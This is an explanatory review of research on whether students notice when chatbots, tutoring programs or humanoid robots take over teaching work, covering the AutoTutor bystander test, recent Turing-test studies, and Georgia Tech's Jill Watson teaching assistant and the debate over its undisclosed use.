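# Replacing teachers with conversational agents and humanoid robots: would students notice, and what evidence exists?

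## What it means to replace a teacher, and three ways a student could notice

Researchers in education, psychology and robotics have studied for more than two decades what happens when a machine does part of a teacher's work. A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a learner in text or speech; the typed kind is usually called a chatbot. A voice assistant is a conversational agent that people talk to, often through a smart speaker. A social robot has a body and is designed to interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. If its body or face looks human, it is a humanoid robot. Substitution means that a machine takes over a task that a teacher or tutor did, from answering a question about a deadline to running a whole lesson.

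Most of the evidence is about replacing a small part of a teacher's work. In a typical experiment, a student exchanges a few typed messages about a question with a right answer, such as a problem in fractions or physics. This is only weak evidence of whether a class would notice if software taught it for a year.

### The work of a teacher

A teacher explains, asks questions, and tells pupils where their answers went wrong. The teacher also keeps thirty children in order, persuades reluctant ones to start work, gets to know each of them, and is sometimes the first adult to notice that something is wrong at home.

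Schools have mostly given machines the tasks of explaining, questioning and correcting. Chatbots answer students' questions, comment on their drafts and suggest replies for human tutors to send. Voice assistants read stories to young children and quiz them about the plot. In *Humanoid Robots as Teachers and a Proposed Code of Practice*, Newton and Newton (2019) describe robots that move around a classroom asking questions, commenting on answers, recognising individual pupils and keeping a record of each conversation. Some teach a second language, where a robot may have an advantage because pupils can give it orders in the new language and feel less embarrassed about mistakes, while a human teacher usually controls the conversation. Others help autistic children get used to social contact. These robots start out almost expressionless, and their operators gradually make them livelier. Newton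 and Newton also include robots that pupils learn to program, that teachers use as tools or that act as learning companions. Only a robot that delivers a unit of instruction more or less by itself comes close to replacing a teacher.

Motivation is a more doubtful case. In the Education Week essay *Teachers, the Robots Are Coming. But That's Not a Bad Thing*, Bushweller (2020) describes an experiment by Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab. The group programmed one version of a puzzle-playing robot to express a "growth mindset", the belief that ability grows with effort, and another to stay neutral. Children who played with the growth-mindset robot persisted more with the puzzles. The experiment compared only the two robots, so it did not test whether a teacher would have encouraged the children better than either.

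Keeping order has largely stayed with adults, who are nearly always in the room when a school tries out a robot. Knowing a pupil is harder to classify. A machine can store everything a child has ever typed to it, which is more than any teacher remembers. Whether that counts as knowing the child depends on how much a teacher's knowledge consists of caring what happens to the child next. Newton and Newton point out that education researchers have called teaching "emotional labor" because teachers have real feelings and act on them. They also note that children confide in robots and even tell them secrets. A child might well tell a machine about trouble at home, and it is unclear whether any adult would hear of it.

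The tasks are also harder to separate than a list suggests. When Education Week asked American teachers which duties robots could take over to help them teach better, the most common answer, from 44 percent, was administrative work such as taking attendance and making copies. Darrell Billington, a social studies teacher in Colorado, objected in an interview with Bushweller that taking attendance is often his only face-to-face moment with some students, and that he uses it to see whether they look happy or sad. Even if a machine recorded attendance perfectly, the school would lose this check, which is not in the job description. Billington was glad to discuss handing over grading, which 30 percent of teachers chose, since spending three minutes on each of 120 essays takes six hours.

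### Three senses of noticing

People who ask whether students would notice a substitution may mean any of three things. The first is detection, where the student correctly identifies a teacher or a message as machine or human. The second is a difference in experience, where the teaching feels colder, clearer, duller or more patient, whether or not the student knows why. Much of that difference depends on what psychologists call relatedness, the feeling of being connected to another person who cares about you. The third is a difference in learning, where the student ends up knowing more or less than she would have otherwise.

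Whether students detect the replacement, how they feel about the lessons and how much they learn can vary separately, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben both get typed help with fractions from a tutor named Sam, who is a chatbot. Ana never suspects this and looks forward to the sessions, but Sam gives away answers too readily, and by June she is worse at fractions than she would have been with a human tutor. Ben guesses in the first week that Sam is a chatbot, because Sam replies within two seconds at midnight. He finds the sessions a little lonely but learns as much as he would have from a person.

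Ana also can't tell by herself whether her tutor affected how much she learned, because she can't see how much she would have learned with the other one. Students know what they detected and experienced, so researchers can ask them about it, but researchers can find a difference in learning only by comparing groups of similar students.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) recounts a study close to Ana's case. Students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, then scored 17 percent worse on exams without it than peers who had never used it. They knew they were using software, so detection was not at issue. Qadir and Mumtaz also cite evidence that a very sociable AI tutor can distract students and lower their performance, and Newton and Newton report the same worry about sociable robots. How pleasant students find the lessons is therefore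 poor evidence of how much they learn.

### How researchers study detection

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must decide which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing. It is much easier for a machine to pass in a classroom. Turing's judge knows that one of the two is a machine and spends the whole conversation trying to identify it, while a student who wants help with homework has no particular reason to wonder who is typing.

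Researchers use three main methods to study whether students notice. They can say nothing and count how many students raise a suspicion unprompted. This is closest to real life, but a student may have suspected and not cared enough to mention it. They can ask students outright to guess whether the teacher is a human or a machine. Everyone then gives an answer, but the question plants the idea and leads some students who had been content to suspect a machine. They can also give transcripts to readers who took no part in the conversation and have them rate how human each speaker seems. This makes it easy to collect hundreds of judgments under identical conditions, but a reader cannot ask a follow-up question and does not need the teacher's help.

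The remaining method is to ask students for their opinions of the teaching, tell them who or what did it, and ask again. This directly measures the effect of the source label, meaning whatever students are told about who wrote or said something, true or not. It also gives indirect evidence of whether they had noticed. A student who had already worked out that the tutor was software has little reason to change her rating when told, so a large drop after disclosure suggests that students had not noticed.

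The benchmark for students' guesses is the chance level, the score that guessing alone would give. With two possible answers and equal numbers of human and machine messages, the chance level is 50 percent, but it changes with the proportion of each. If nine in ten messages come from people and the students know it, a student can be right 90 percent of the time by always answering "human", without reading any of the messages.

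A share of correct guesses also needs the false alarms beside it, the cases in which someone takes a human for a machine. Suppose a student reads ten messages from a tutor and ten from a chatbot and calls all twenty machine-made. She has caught every one of the chatbot's messages, which sounds impressive until one learns that she also accused the tutor ten times out of ten. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall share of correct answers is

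(H + 1 − F) / 2

where H is the share of machine messages that students call machine-made and F is the share of human messages that they call machine-made. If H is 0.70 and F is 0.60, students are right 55 percent of the time and can barely tell the difference. If H is 0.70 and F is 0.20, they are right 75 percent of the time. A researcher who reported only that students spotted 70 percent of the chatbot's messages would have described both groups in the same words.

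False alarms matter more when machines are rare. If a chatbot writes 10 of every 100 messages on a course forum, that sharper group of students, with H at 0.70 and F at 0.20, would flag 7 of the chatbot's messages and 18 of the 90 that people wrote, so most of the messages they flagged would be from people.

The number of guesses also matters. Someone who guesses by flipping a coin has about a 41 percent chance of getting eleven or more out of twenty right, so 55 percent correct on twenty messages is little evidence that students can tell the difference. On a thousand independent guesses, luck would produce a score of 55 percent or higher in only about one in a thousand such tests. Students who are right only 35 percent of the time over many guesses do perceive some difference between the messages but label them the wrong way round, perhaps because the chatbot's replies were longer and kinder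 than the tutor's.

### Designs for comparing teaching

To find out whether a machine changes what students learn, researchers prefer a randomized trial, which assigns students by lottery to either the machine or an alternative. Without the lottery, the students who choose a chatbot may be unusually keen or desperate, and their marks would reflect that as much as the chatbot. The choice of alternative matters just as much. A trial showing that students learn more from a chatbot than from a worksheet doesn't show that they would learn more from it than from a tutor, so it is weak evidence about replacing teachers even when the result is large and the lottery was fair.

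In a within-subject design, every student tries both conditions and serves as their own comparison. This takes fewer students because differences between people don't affect the comparison. However, the first condition can affect the second. A pupil who has just learned fractions from a person will do well with the robot afterward. Researchers handle this by having half the students start with the robot. Contrast between the conditions is harder to deal with. A student who meets a human tutor on Monday and a machine on Tuesday may notice differences they would have missed if they had met only one, as is usual in a school.

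In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human poses as a machine, the reverse of Turing's test. The human types the robot's lines or steers its arms while students believe they are dealing with software. This lets researchers test how children respond to a talking robot before anyone has built one that talks well. Because a person supplies the competence, the design also separates the effect of the robot's label or body from the effect of the software's competence, but a good result does not show that a real robot could do the job.

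Trials use tests with different scales, so researchers usually convert the result to an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If the standard deviation is 15 points and the chatbot group averages 3 points more, the effect size is 0.2 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

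The case for replacing teachers often rests on a finding of no difference, which needs careful interpretation. In a trial with 100 students in each group, the margin of error on the effect size is roughly 0.28 SD either way, so a result of zero is consistent with a machine that teaches as well as the tutor or one that teaches noticeably worse. The margin is wider when researchers assign whole classes rather than individual students, as schools often require. Short trials can also make a machine look better than it is. Newton and Newton warn of a novelty effect, extra interest or learning that fades as a new device becomes familiar, and a week-long trial can't distinguish this from a lasting benefit.

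### Why the question arises now

Until a few years ago, tutoring software mostly chose among replies its designers had written in advance, and a student who said something they hadn't expected soon got an answer that made no sense. Chatbots based on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, reply fluently to almost anything. Their answers can be wrong but are seldom incoherent, so students have lost what used to be the easiest clue that they were talking to a machine.

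Students have also started using chatbots without waiting for schools to decide. In a survey in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 70 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 reported using AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 14 percent worked with a purpose-built AI tutor, and most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is less clear how often this displaces a teacher. When the same survey asked teenagers what they usually do first when they get stuck, 10 percent chose an AI tool and 26 percent chose asking a teacher or parent. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports a different survey from the same organisation, in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would go to a chatbot before a trusted adult. The questions differ enough to explain some of the gap, since the first offered six ways of getting unstuck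 and the second compared chatbots with adults. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked teenagers whether today's AI would do various jobs better or worse than the people who do them for a living. Teaching a skill was the only job on which more teenagers favoured AI, by 34 percent to 26.

Teachers were more skeptical when Education Week surveyed them for its January 2020 issue. In that survey, 84 percent disagreed that "student learning would likely improve" if more teachers had "AI-powered robots working with them as classroom assistants". A separate question asked about replacing chronically low-performing teachers with robots, and more than 90 percent expected no improvement. Both questions predate ChatGPT by almost three years, and neither was about chatbots. Judging by Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact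 on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), teachers polled in 2026 take the technology more seriously, though they could expect a large effect without welcoming it.

UNESCO and its partners project that the world will need 50 million more teachers by 2030, 44 million of them in primary and secondary schools, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). This shortage changes what counts as a fair comparison. If a class has a good teacher, a machine should be compared with her. But if a post has been empty for a year, a machine that does much worse than a good teacher might still be better than what the children have, and a trial against expert tutors would miss that.

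Altus Schools in San Diego spent half a million dollars on humanoid robots that run on ChatGPT (Ticong, 2026, *Students Meet $500K ChatGPT Robots in New Classroom AI Test*). A district in Salamanca, New York, bought a humanoid robot for nearly $60,000 but paused its plan to use it after objections (NPR, *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher*). In September 2026 a New York legislator responded with a bill, *An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), that would require school districts to forbid humanoid robots to lead lessons, tutor pupils, grade work or do any other instructional job that normally belongs to certified staff. The bill, which has not become law, applies only to machines with a body, so a chatbot could still tutor the same pupils from a laptop.

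## Students judging single tutoring messages: the AutoTutor test of 2002

In 1997 a group at the University of Memphis began developing AutoTutor, a program that tutors through conversation. It taught college students basic computer literacy (hardware, operating systems, the internet) and later Newtonian physics. An animated face spoke its lines in a synthetic voice, and the student typed replies. In 2002 two of the developers published a test of whether students could tell its messages from those of human tutors.

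### How AutoTutor chose its next message

AutoTutor's designers began by studying ordinary tutors. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) describes about 100 hours of sessions led by graduate and high-school students with little training in teaching. These tutors seldom worked out exactly what a student had misunderstood. They asked a question, listened to an attempt, quickly judged it, helped improve the answer and checked that the student followed. A program could copy much of this because the tutors managed with only a rough idea of what the student was thinking.

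An AutoTutor lesson opened with a question from a prepared script. For each question, the script listed the points a good answer should contain, called expectations, and some common student mistakes. The program classified each typed reply as a statement, a "what" or "why" type of question, a yes/no question, a stock phrase, or the completion of a sentence the tutor had left unfinished.

If the reply was a statement, the program scored it by latent semantic analysis. This statistical method uses a large collection of text to place any passage at a point in a space with many dimensions, so that passages about similar things lie in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the student's words, u, and an expected point, v:

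cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is near 1 when the two passages are very similar and near 0 when they have almost nothing in common. When the cosine passed a set threshold, the program treated the point as covered. The method ignores word order, so "the car pushes the truck" and "the truck pushes the car" get the same score, which is a problem in a physics lesson.

A set of rules then used these scores to select the next move. If a point was still missing, the program could "pump" the student for more ("What else?"), give a hint, or prompt for a particular missing word. If none of that worked, it stated the point itself, a move called an assertion. If the student showed signs of a known mistake, the program gave a correction. In an example from Nye and colleagues, a student is explaining why two falling objects have the same acceleration. The program pumps for more, hints that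 the student should talk about acceleration, explains the word when the student asks what it means, and finally prompts for the direction in which gravity acts.

AutoTutor took these messages from the script. The program decided which one to send, but people had written the words.

### The bystander test

Person and Graesser (2002), in *Human or Computer?*, used what they called a bystander Turing test, in which students read someone else's conversation and judged only its last message. In Turing's test the judge questions the machine directly, but Person and Graesser avoided this because human tutors took noticeably longer than AutoTutor to reply and made typing errors that the speech software would have mispronounced.

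The researchers drew 282 conversations at random from several thousand between college students and AutoTutor. In each one they deleted one AutoTutor message and everything after it. Six skilled computer literacy tutors read the shortened conversations and wrote what they would have said next. Each student judge then received 36 conversations, 18 ending with AutoTutor's own message and 18 with a human tutor's. AutoTutor had produced every earlier tutor message in all 36.

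The judges rated each final message from 1 (definitely a human) to 6 (definitely a computer). The first study used 64 University of Memphis students who were taking or had finished a computer literacy course. The second used 24 undergraduates at Rhodes College, who also rated how well each message suited the conversation and how effective it was as teaching.

| Average rating, 1 to 6 | AutoTutor's messages | Human tutors' messages | t-test |
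|---|---|---|---|
| Human or computer? (Memphis) | 3.52 | 3.62 | t = 1.45, p > .10 |
| Human or computer? (Rhodes) | 3.72 | 3.82 | t = 0.68, p > .10 |
| Suits the conversation (Rhodes) | 4.07 | 4.13 | t = 0.44, p > .50 |
| Effective teaching (Rhodes) | 3.76 | 3.81 | t = 0.30, p > .10 |

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. With this many messages, the result has to reach about 2 to count as a reliable difference, and none of the results came close. Both groups rated the human tutors' messages very slightly more computer-like than AutoTutor's. The Memphis students put 52 percent of all the messages on the computer side of the scale, so they must have mistaken many of the human tutors' messages for a computer's.

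### Why the result is weaker than it looks

The human tutors were adding one line to a conversation that AutoTutor had been running, and Person and Graesser acknowledged that the tutors may have unintentionally picked up its clipped style. People had also written AutoTutor's lines, so the students were comparing one short human-written sentence with another. They could judge little except whether the sentence suited that moment in the conversation. Person and Graesser suggested that future studies include randomly chosen messages to test whether students could judge this. If students couldn't tell a random message from a sensible one, their failure to tell human from computer would mean little.

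The transcripts also left out the most obvious clue, which was how long each tutor took to respond. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports that in typed physics tutoring, human tutors took an average of 24.4 seconds per turn, against 1.6 seconds for AutoTutor. A student in a live chat would hardly need to read the messages to tell the two apart, although a developer could remove this clue by making the program wait.

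Judging single messages could also miss faults that become noticeable over a longer session. VanLehn and colleagues report that their computer tutors often failed to recognize a correct statement and made the student repeat it. If this happened once, the tutor could seem merely fussy, but over half an hour it would start to seem like a machine, or at least a very poor listener. Person and Graesser were careful to claim a pass only for individual messages.

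The reported figures for Memphis give a 95 percent range for the average difference, from human messages seeming 0.24 points more computer-like to seeming 0.04 points less so. This rules out a large average gap for these messages, but averages can hide students who do see a difference. If half the class thought blunt messages came from computers and the other half thought they came from busy teachers, every student might sort the messages perfectly into two piles, and the ratings would still cancel out. Detecting this requires scoring each student separately, but Person and Graesser averaged the ratings for each message and compared 72 messages of one kind with 72 of the other.

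Readers can also miss real differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked them to pick out the human answer. Their sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who is guessing, was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source of the GPT-5 and human answers with 92.5 percent accuracy, so the answers differed in plain ways that people mostly didn't use.

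### Which messages students called good teaching

The Rhodes students' teaching ratings varied with the type of message but hardly at all with who had written it. Summaries averaged 4.39, assertions 4.04 and corrections 3.96, while pumps, prompts and hints all averaged between 3.52 and 3.54. Brief feedback scored 4.33, but there were only three examples. The students rated messages that gave them information higher than messages that required them to produce it.

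Person and Graesser thought this conflicted with research on learning, which favors making students explain things for themselves. I think their interpretation is reasonable, though the ratings don't prove it.

A bystander who reads a hint doesn't see how the student responds, so they can't tell whether it leads to a good answer two turns later. A school that chose its tutoring software by student ratings would probably end up with a program that explains a lot and asks few questions.

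### Learning with AutoTutor and with human tutors

VanLehn and colleagues measured physics learning directly. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 98 students who had already studied college physics to a typed chat with a physics instructor, AutoTutor, another tutoring program, Why2-Atlas, or short written lessons. Everyone worked through the same ten problems, such as whether a car or a truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision. Students with a human tutor knew it was a human, so the experiment tested only learning.

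After adjustment for their starting scores, students averaged 77 percent on the multiple-choice test with the human tutors, 76 percent with AutoTutor, 78 percent with Why2-Atlas and 79 percent with the written lessons. With roughly 20 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. AutoTutor's similar score to the human tutors is also less impressive because students did about as well with the written lessons, which took about an hour compared with three for AutoTutor. Human tutoring took over four and a half hours, more than half of which students spent waiting for replies.

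AutoTutor's measured advantage depended heavily on the comparison. In another experiment, students who used AutoTutor scored about 1 SD higher than students who read textbook passages without answering questions, and the textbook readers did no better than students who had studied nothing. Nye and colleagues put AutoTutor's average advantage over reading at about 0.8 SD.

Human tutors had a better chance to show an advantage with beginners. Among students who had never taken college physics, those who talked aloud with a tutor scored 0.65 SD higher than those who typed to one. VanLehn and colleagues then compared spoken human tutoring with both programs and the written lessons, again with beginners, and found no reliable difference overall. But among the students with the lowest starting scores, the human tutor's students averaged 62 percent on the multiple-choice test after adjustment, compared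 with 46 percent for AutoTutor's. A larger trial is needed to confirm this gap, because the groups had nine and ten students and the evidence that weaker students responded differently from stronger ones was borderline (p = .09). If the gap is real, AutoTutor would have been a poor substitute for the students who knew least, and ratings of single messages would not have revealed this.

### Educators compare human tutors with a language model

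Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and other universities, updated the bystander method in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025). They took 210 school mathematics problems and found two conversations about each, one with a human tutor and one with a program called MWPTutor. MWPTutor wraps a GPT-4 model in fixed rules that stop it from giving students wrong feedback. The researchers considered using GPT-4o without such rules, but found faults in its tutoring on 6 of 30 problems.

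Thirty-five people with teaching experience read the first five turns of both conversations side by side and judged which tutor was better. The judges were not told that any of the tutors might be software. Five judges compared each pair on four qualities: engagement, empathy, conciseness, and scaffolding, which means helping a student reach the answer without giving it away.

The program did better than the human on all four, though its lead on engagement was small enough to be due to chance. On empathy, 80 percent of the judges preferred the program more often than the human. But the margins were modest. On scaffolding, the average split among five judges was equivalent to about 2.8 votes for the program and 2.2 for the human, and the judges often disagreed.

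This design fixes one weakness of the 2002 test, because the human tutors held their own conversations instead of finishing a machine's. But it has other weaknesses. A language model played the student in every conversation, and the human tutors knew it, which gave them little reason to be kind. They also typed without a spell-checker, and the researchers suspect that the tutors' errors put the judges off. The five-turn limit may have mattered too. The judges found the program more concise, even though its full conversations were longer than the human's in 135 of the 210 pairs.

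The judges clearly preferred the program on engagement when it began from the correct part of the student's work. They preferred the human when the program ignored the student's attempt and started the problem again. The study can't show whether the judges would have recognized the program, because they were asked which tutor was better.

### Current models when the judge is trying to catch them

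In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In each, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. To check that judges could detect a weak machine, the researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which judges took for the human only 23 percent of the time. Person and Graesser had wanted random messages to provide the same check.

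*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time when the test was repeated with longer, 15-minute games. They picked ELIZA 17 percent of the time.

These results depended on the researchers telling the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture, which would be a strange persona for a tutor. With only a basic instruction to pass as human, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games. Judges also tended to be right when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something that any AI should know, and a tutor can't easily pretend not to know the subject. A student who tried to identify a chatbot tutor might therefore do better than these judges.

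All of this evidence comes from text. AutoTutor's students heard a synthetic voice, which the bystander test left out, and people still recognize machines more easily by voice than by writing. In the tests of spoken conversation in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers of English to be human 86.7 percent of the time, and no system was judged human more than 37.8 percent of the time.

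## An online teaching assistant that students took for a person: Jill Watson at Georgia Tech

AutoTutor's judges knew they were looking for a machine, and they read other people's conversations. In 2016 the Georgia Institute of Technology tried something closer to a real substitution. For most of a term, a program called Jill Watson answered students' questions about their coursework under a human name, and nobody told the students it was a program.

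### How the program answered

Jill Watson was an online teaching assistant in Knowledge-Based Artificial Intelligence, a course in Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science. The course's roughly 300 students posted about 10,000 messages a term on a discussion forum. According to the Georgia Tech news release *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant*, this was far more than the professor, Ashok Goel, and his eight teaching assistants could handle. But students kept asking the same questions, such as where to find a reading, and the forum held about 40,000 postings from earlier terms.

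In *Jill Watson*, Goel and Polepeddi (2018) describe the first version of the program as a memory of old questions and their answers, sorted into categories. Software from IBM's Watson platform assigned each new question to a category and retrieved an answer linked to it. The program returned the answer only if the software's confidence in the category was above 97 percent. Otherwise, a human assistant replied.

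That 97 percent was the software's estimate of its own reliability, and the share of correct answers could be lower. Goel (2020), in *AI-Powered Learning*, reports that about 80 percent of answers were correct in spring 2017, when the program answered about a fifth of the questions. Goel and Polepeddi report 91 percent for the same term, but only for questions about the three assignments, which are probably the most predictable kind.

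At first the program matched keywords and sometimes gave irrelevant answers. When a student wanted to organise a meet-up to go over the video lessons, it recommended a textbook to go with them. The team kept these early answers in a forum that students couldn't see, and human assistants passed on only the good ones. The program began posting by itself in March, and Goel told the class on 26 April that Jill was a program, so it had run unsupervised for only about a month.

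### Who suspected it in the spring

A few students suspected that Jill was a computer. Tyson Bailey wondered about it on the forum in February, reasoning that a course on artificial intelligence might well have one hidden in it. *Imagine Discovering That Your Teaching Assistant Really Is a Robot* (Korn, 2016), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two more cases. Jill once used the word "design" instead of referring to a project or exam, and a student joked that someone named Watson could be a computer. Kowsalya Subramanian grew suspicious because the assistants replied so fast. She looked them up online and found profiles for the others, but "Jill Watson" returned so many results that she gave up.

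Goel's later statement that students did not recognise Jill is therefore a little too strong, though most seem to have been fooled. Barric Reed had spent two years at IBM building hardware for Watson, but the name didn't make him suspicious. Another student had been about to nominate Jill as an outstanding assistant.

Students also accused a human assistant, Lalith Polepeddi, who had helped build the program, of being a computer because he answered so quickly. Bailey asked Goel whether he was a computer too, after Goel emailed to praise his first assignment. These accounts describe individuals and give no count, so they can't show how many students had doubts they didn't voice, or whether Bailey had noticed anything in Jill's messages.

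### The guessing game in the autumn

Goel could no longer keep the idea secret, so at the start of the autumn term he told the 400 students that some of their assistants might be computers, without saying which. Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* reports that two programs worked alongside 13 people. "Ian Braun" was the original Jill under a new name and answered routine questions. "Stacy Sisko" welcomed students when they introduced themselves, and posted a preview and a summary of each week. All the human assistants except the head assistant also used pseudonyms, so that students couldn't look them up.

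At the end of term, the students voted on which assistants were human. Slightly more than 50 percent correctly identified Stacy as a computer, and 16 percent correctly identified Ian as one. More than 10 percent mistook two of the human assistants for computers.

Psychologists combine correct detections and false alarms in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each assistant gives a student a stronger or weaker impression of being a machine, and that these impressions vary along a bell curve. The measure is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression a machine gives and the average impression a person gives:

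d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is again the share of students who correctly identify the program, and F the share who raise a false alarm. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.16) is −0.99 and z(0.10) is −1.28. With false alarms at 10 percent, d′ is about 1.3 for Stacy and 0.3 for Ian. A d′ of zero would mean that students couldn't tell the program from a person.

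The inputs are rounded figures from a press release, and the false alarm rate is the least certain of them. "More than 10 percent" could mean 11 or 15, and it covers only two of the 13 human assistants. Students presumably suspected those two most, so the average for all 13 was probably lower.

| Share who took a human assistant for a computer | d′ for Stacy | d′ for Ian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.9 | 0.9 |
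| 10 percent | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 percent | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Ian's score could therefore be anywhere from zero to respectable. But the gap between the two programs is 1.0 in every row, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out the false alarm rate.

If every student had picked two of the 15 assistants at random, 13 percent would have picked Ian, not far below the actual 16 percent. It is unclear how many names each student could choose, or how many of the 400 voted. The votes also weren't independent, since students traded theories on the forum all term and one persuasive post could have swayed dozens of them.

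### Routine answers and small talk

Stacy's job, replying to students' introductions, probably revealed that it was a program. Goel and Polepeddi report that it replied to more than 40 percent of them, which in a class of 400 could mean some 160 welcomes, mostly in the first week. The program looked for familiar concepts in each introduction and used them to choose a prepared reply, which might comment on the student's city or employer. One such welcome looks friendly, but anyone who scrolled through thirty had a good chance of seeing the pattern.

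Ian's answers gave students much less to go on. A person and a program would both answer a question about a word limit by stating the limit, and Ian's replies came from a stock of earlier answers. Human assistants were hardly more expressive. Eric Wilson, who had asked Jill for help in the spring, told Korn that he saw no personality in its posts, and that he expected none from a teaching assistant. Ian did slip by reusing old material. Christopher Cassion told WABE (2017), an Atlanta radio station, about an assistant whose answer was correct but quoted something "nowhere to be found" in the course, because the quotation came from an earlier term.

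But the two programs differed in how often they posted as well as in subject matter. Stacy posted far more, so students had more evidence for judging whether it was a program. Ian answered fewer questions than Goel had expected, and Goel suspected that some students were rewording theirs to trip up the computer. Ian would usually have stayed silent when a question was reworded, which made it harder to identify as a program. A fairer test would have had both programs post equally often.

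Small talk also went wrong in a way that students might notice without realizing they were dealing with a machine. *Jill Watson Doesn't Care if You're Pregnant* (Eicher, Polepeddi and Goel, 2017) reports that the welcoming program could congratulate a student who was about to become a father, but did not react to "I'm pregnant". The program had learned from past introductions, and about 85 percent of students in the degree were men. A pregnant student who got a bare "Welcome to the class!" might conclude that her teaching assistant was cold. The paper has no data on how much this affected anyone.

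### Why the secret held

The program had a narrow job and could skip any part of it. A judge in a Turing test can keep questioning a program until it says something absurd. On the forum, when the program couldn't handle a student's question, a human colleague answered it, and the student couldn't tell that the program had skipped it. The colleagues also covered for its mistakes. When Jill misused the word "design", Polepeddi posted that he thought Jill was using it as a catch-all.

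The forum also hid the program's speed, which would have revealed AutoTutor as a program in a live chat. Jill checked for new questions every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., hours the team chose partly to match those of human assistants. Wilson waited 13 minutes to learn that he couldn't edit feedback after submitting it. Students don't expect to meet an online assistant in person, and Jill's name was on the staff list, so a student would have needed a particular reason to doubt that Jill was a person.

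These conditions limit how far the result generalizes. Georgia Tech showed that a program can do a small part of a teaching assistant's work unnoticed when several people do the rest, but nobody there tried to replace the whole team. Students with unusual or personal problems, who might have noticed most easily, were also the most likely to get a human reply.

Goel also credited the programs with livelier discussion, since students averaged close to 38 comments each that autumn, up from 32 a year earlier. The game may explain some of the increase, because students had a mystery to discuss and about 40 of them were building chatbots of their own.

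### From a secret to an open label

Georgia Tech's review board for research on people had approved the deception in advance. Eicher and colleagues argue that testing whether Jill came across as human required secrecy, because students who knew it was a program would have judged its messages differently and might have worded their questions for a computer. They also argue that these students had little to lose. Most were graduate students in computer science who had chosen a course on AI, many might go on to build such programs, and a term of guessing taught them what such programs are like for users. By then the practice was well known to new students.

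That last point can't justify the first term, when nobody could have known. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in Korn's report that people should always know whether they are talking to a machine. Goel's team replied that no student had complained. That is somewhat reassuring, but the students who gave their reactions had just finished a course with the people who had fooled them, and were probably more amused than most people would be.

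The team built another assistant, Noelle King, for a free introductory programming course. Unlike Jill Watson, it told students that it was a program. These students had shown no interest in AI and often had little or no human help, so the assistant also told them where to report a wrong or confusing answer.

In 2019 Goel stopped hiding the program's identity in the master's courses as well, and moved it to a separate forum thread that identified it as a virtual assistant. He argued on ethical grounds that students should know when they are dealing with one, and conceded that the original experiment had involved "a degree of deception". He also wanted the program to learn from students' feedback on its answers, which is much easier if students know they are correcting a program. At about the same time, the team stopped using the archive of old answers, partly because of the pregnancy problem,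 and had the program answer from the course syllabus.

The program's label changed what students asked it. Under the name "AI teaching assistant", it received 60 questions in the first weeks of autumn 2019, and only 22 were within its scope. Others were questions like "What is the meaning of life?" The team then renamed it a "syllabus agent", and over the same number of weeks it could handle 72 of the 80 questions it received. The same students saw both names, one after the other, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a survey that summer, many students found the program likable, but most didn't think it very human-like. Goel blamed the loss of the human-written answers, though the label may also have contributed.

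### What the ChatGPT version has shown

The current Jill Watson searches the course materials for relevant passages, has a language model answer from those passages alone, and then checks whether the passages support the answer. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Jill Watson*, tested it on 150 student-written questions about an AI course. Human markers passed 76.7 percent of its answers, compared with 31.3 percent for a rival OpenAI tool that used the same model and 26.0 percent for the older Jill Watson. The older version was at a disadvantage because it could handle only course logistics, while the test also covered the textbook and lectures. The markers judged about 2 of the new version's 35 wrong answers (5.7 percent) potentially harmful to students.

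Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson* reports accuracy of about 75 to 97 percent on larger sets of computer-generated questions. The program did best on textbooks, where it usually got more than 90 percent right. It did worst on syllabuses, at 75 to 80 percent, although the first Jill was built to answer questions about rules and deadlines. These results come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

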